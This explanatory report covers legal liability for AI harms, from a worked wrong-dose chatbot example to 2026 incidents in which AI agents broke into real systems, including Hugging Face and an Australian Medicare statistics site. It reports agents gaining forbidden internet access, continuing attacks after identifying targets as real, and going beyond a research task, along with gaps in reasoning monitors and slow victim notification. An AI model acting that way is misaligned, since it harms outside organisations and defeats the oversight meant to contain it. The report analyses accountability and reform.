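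The governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. Early versions of the bill, from 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and developers could have used certification as a defence against injury claims. The legislature later amended the bill, so the law may differ from those versions. The proposed defence would have shifted losses from developers to deployers, users and victims. It has some merit if certification is demanding, because it rewards developers for letting outsiders inspect their work. But a certificate describes only the version the inspectors saw. Without a special defence, it would still be evidence of care, and its weight should depend on how much the model had changed by the time of the injury.

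### One wrong dose, divided five ways

Suppose the medicine chatbot sometimes recommends the normal dose of a painkiller for patients with kidney disease, who need much less. The daughter mentions her father's illness but is still told the normal dose. He takes the pills for a week, and his losses come to $500,000. The percentages below are invented, and a real jury might choose quite different ones.

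| What happened | Developer | Pharmacy | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The developer knew of the fault and told nobody. The pharmacy used the model unchanged after ordinary tests. The daughter saw only the word "experimental". | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| B. As in A, but the developer described the fault to the pharmacy and recommended a dose check, which the pharmacy did not add. | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| C. As in A, but the developer had supplied a working dose check, and the pharmacy switched it off to make answers faster. | 15% | 80% | 5% |
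| D. As in A, but a pharmacist had told the daughter the correct dose that morning, and she followed the chatbot instead. | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| E. As in B, but the pharmacy also showed a specific warning beside the answer, and the daughter had heard the correct dose from a pharmacist. | 15% | 30% | 55% |

In B, the developer's warning gives the pharmacy the knowledge it lacked in A, so the pharmacy becomes the party best placed to prevent the harm. The developer keeps a share of the fault because it continued to supply a dangerously faulty model. In C, the pharmacy's own change removes a safeguard that would have worked. In D, the daughter knows the right answer, but she has a reason to hesitate because both sources carry the pharmacy's name. That excuse is much weaker in E, where the warning identifies which source to distrust. The companies still pay some of the damages in E, because a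 cheap dose check would have protected her father from her mistake.

Where each party pays only its own share, the father in case E could collect $225,000 from the two companies and would have to seek the other $275,000 from his daughter. Under the EU directive, he could claim all $500,000 from any company that counted as a manufacturer of the defective chatbot. If the daughter had taken the pills herself and been 55 per cent at fault, she could recover $225,000 in California and nothing in Florida. An EU court could reduce her compensation or refuse it.

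## Failures during testing and internal use

When a model harms an outsider during a test that has no users, its developer cannot argue that a user should have been more careful. The companies could argue this in every version of the wrong-dose example, because the daughter could have checked the packet. In 2026 several developers admitted that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The victims had not agreed to any terms or seen any warning. Limiting the release did not protect them, since some of the models had never been released outside the company.

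### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, attributes most of the activity to a research model meant only for internal use. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test material into a public dataset.

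Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By 21 July, OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public.

OpenAI bears most of the responsibility, because it built the models, ran the test and had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent get forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests. The managers who handled that problem did not realise the significance of what the team had seen. That is unlikely to help OpenAI in court, since the law generally treats what employees learn in their work as known to the company.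 OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

OpenAI was already using automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so the July version might have done worse. Still, under the Learned Hand formula, the burden of extending an existing monitor to a test of hacking ability looks small compared with the possible harm.

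It is hard to blame Hugging Face much, because nobody had known about the flaws in its software and it detected the attack before OpenAI did. A customer of the cloud company Modal was less careful. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, quoted in Willison (2026), said the customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it without compromising Modal's own platform.

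Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning runs that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a better stopping rule than OpenAI had for GPT-4o because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

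### The American inquiries

Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack, and the company agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting misbehaviour.

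Hawley relied partly on an outside assessment by METR, which found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's answers could matter to a lawsuit because they might show who knew about the warnings when the tests resumed.

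Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

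### Fewer safeguards inside the company

Developers often switch off safeguards during tests to see what the model itself can do. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. It found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own figure from one type of test, but even a much smaller reduction would matter.

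Suppose the public version of a model breaks into somebody's system once in 10 million tasks, and the version used internally, which has no safeguards, does so once in 100,000. A developer that runs a million tasks internally would then cause about ten break-ins, as many as its customers would cause with 100 million tasks. A risk estimate based only on the number of users would miss the internal break-ins.

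Keeping a model internal prevents people outside the company from misusing it. Releasing it would not have made OpenAI's tests safer, since the company would still have run them without the safeguards. A developer that wants to limit harm to outsiders has to control who can use a model, how many tasks it performs, and what it can access.

### Tests run by a contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Irregular, a company that checks AI models for security risks, supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access,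 but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, software that Claude had put online ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen records would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the six. Rare failures can therefore go unnoticed in internal tests, just as they can in a public trial, and internal tests have no users to report them.

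OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Meta disclosed another a day later, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective, but did not identify the model or the victim. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called the statement "very brief and vague". In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

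Google did not confirm until September that Gemini had broken into three company systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July. Constantin argues that a single supplier's badly configured test environment is mainly a failure of supplier management, whereas four companies independently losing control of their models would reveal more about what the models can do.

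### Irregular's explanation

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, attributes the incidents to "human oversight". Irregular's staff had invented a company for one of the tests and did not notice that its name matched a real website. A few models then attacked the website, even though their instructions gave the simulated target's location. Irregular says it has fixed the problem, ensured that the affected parties were notified and started to review more of the models' actions by hand.

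Irregular also says the later disclosures all concern the same underlying issue from a single test scenario. That may be true of the cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular does not say how many incidents there were. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," said Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

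The UK's AI Security Institute handled a comparable problem better that summer. When models took unauthorised actions in its own tests, it named the models, published the number of incidents and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review. It also said it had found no harm. A testing contractor could report the same information without identifying its victims.

### Dividing the blame

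Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have checked the internet connection beforehand or watched the tests as they ran, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Anthropic's position is more convincing. Irregular was clearly at fault, because it controlled the test environment and chose the company name. But the developers supplied models that could hack, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards that normally prevent misuse. In all four runs of Anthropic's most serious case, the model eventually identified the target as real and continued. That failure came from the model, so Irregular cannot be responsible for everything that went wrong.

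The schedule may also have contributed. Irregular says such tests usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. If the developers set those deadlines to suit their launches, they share responsibility for any checks Irregular had no time to do.

Under American law, a company that hires an independent contractor is often not liable for the contractor's carelessness, though it remains liable for its own. It can also be liable for the contractor's carelessness if the work is especially dangerous, and a victim could argue that letting an AI model practise hacking without its usual safeguards is especially dangerous. The contract between Meta and Irregular might determine which of them ultimately pays.

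Some of the victims had poor security. Anthropic's models got in by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords, and Irregular says the real website "lacked several common security practices". If a victim spent $200,000 on repairs and a court assigned 50 per cent of the fault to the developer, 40 per cent to the contractor and 10 per cent to the victim, the victim would recover $180,000. A much larger reduction for poor security would be hard to justify, because the victim had no part in the test and no reason to expect it.

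### Harm that existing law may miss

An outsider may find it harder to win a claim over an internal model than over a released one. Strict product liability probably does not cover a model that a company has never distributed, and businesses cannot claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

The victim would normally have to prove that the developer was negligent, or persuade a court that these tests are like blasting with explosives, where a company must pay for the damage however careful it was. California's AB 316 stops developers from arguing that their agents acted on their own, but the victim must still prove the rest of the claim. Criminal law is also hard to apply, because hacking offences usually require a person to have intended the unauthorised access.

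In August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not answered questions about whether victims were considering legal action or the police had been in touch. In their own accounts of the incidents, Anthropic and Irregular promised to help the affected organisations but did not mention compensation. An organisation that never noticed the intrusion cannot ask for compensation unless somebody tells it about the intrusion.

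### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. Tighter control of hacking tests alone would not have prevented this breach, because the agent had not been told to hack anything, unlike the models in the other cases.

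OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to start searching old records. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government learned of the breach only from the email.

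| Incident | Who noticed the breach first | Time between the developer's discovery and its notice to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 1 day |
| Anthropic's three cases | Anthropic | 3 days; Anthropic was still trying to reach one organisation on 30 July |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | At least 29 days |

OpenAI may have moved quickly in the first case partly because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, whereas nobody in Australia was asking questions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

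Kwon apologised at the hearing and called the company's response "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. That could justify a delay of a few days, but a victim needs very little information to start looking for damage and closing the security hole. OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and to update them as it learns more. It is also reviewing tests going back to November 2025. By the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

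Services Australia is partly responsible for the flaw in its website and for failing to notice the intrusion. It also took almost 36 hours to start work on OpenAI's email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. But these delays were short compared with the 83 days between the breach and the email.

### What Australia plans to change

On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The government plans to set up an AI safety regulator and will consider requiring developers to report incidents within a fixed time. It did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

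OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty. HeadTopics reports that the agent had not broken any current law and that Albanese described the breach as minor. The police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no investigator or court has tested the claim that the agent acted legally.

The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company if a model it developed engaged in harmful activity and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anybody intended a break-in, which would close much of the gap in the criminal law. A developer could defend itself with evidence of its precautions, so records of monitoring and stopping rules would become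 more valuable.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts to run. EU data protection law gives companies 72 hours after discovering a leak of personal data to tell the regulator. Under the same deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had the incident on record, and it could even give a company a reason not to look. A good law would therefore also require developers to monitor their internal agents and search their records.

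Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This is sensible because an honest report can give prosecutors and claimants evidence they would otherwise lack. The protection should not cover the cost of repairing a victim's systems, because the victim would then have to pay it, however promptly the developer reported the failure.
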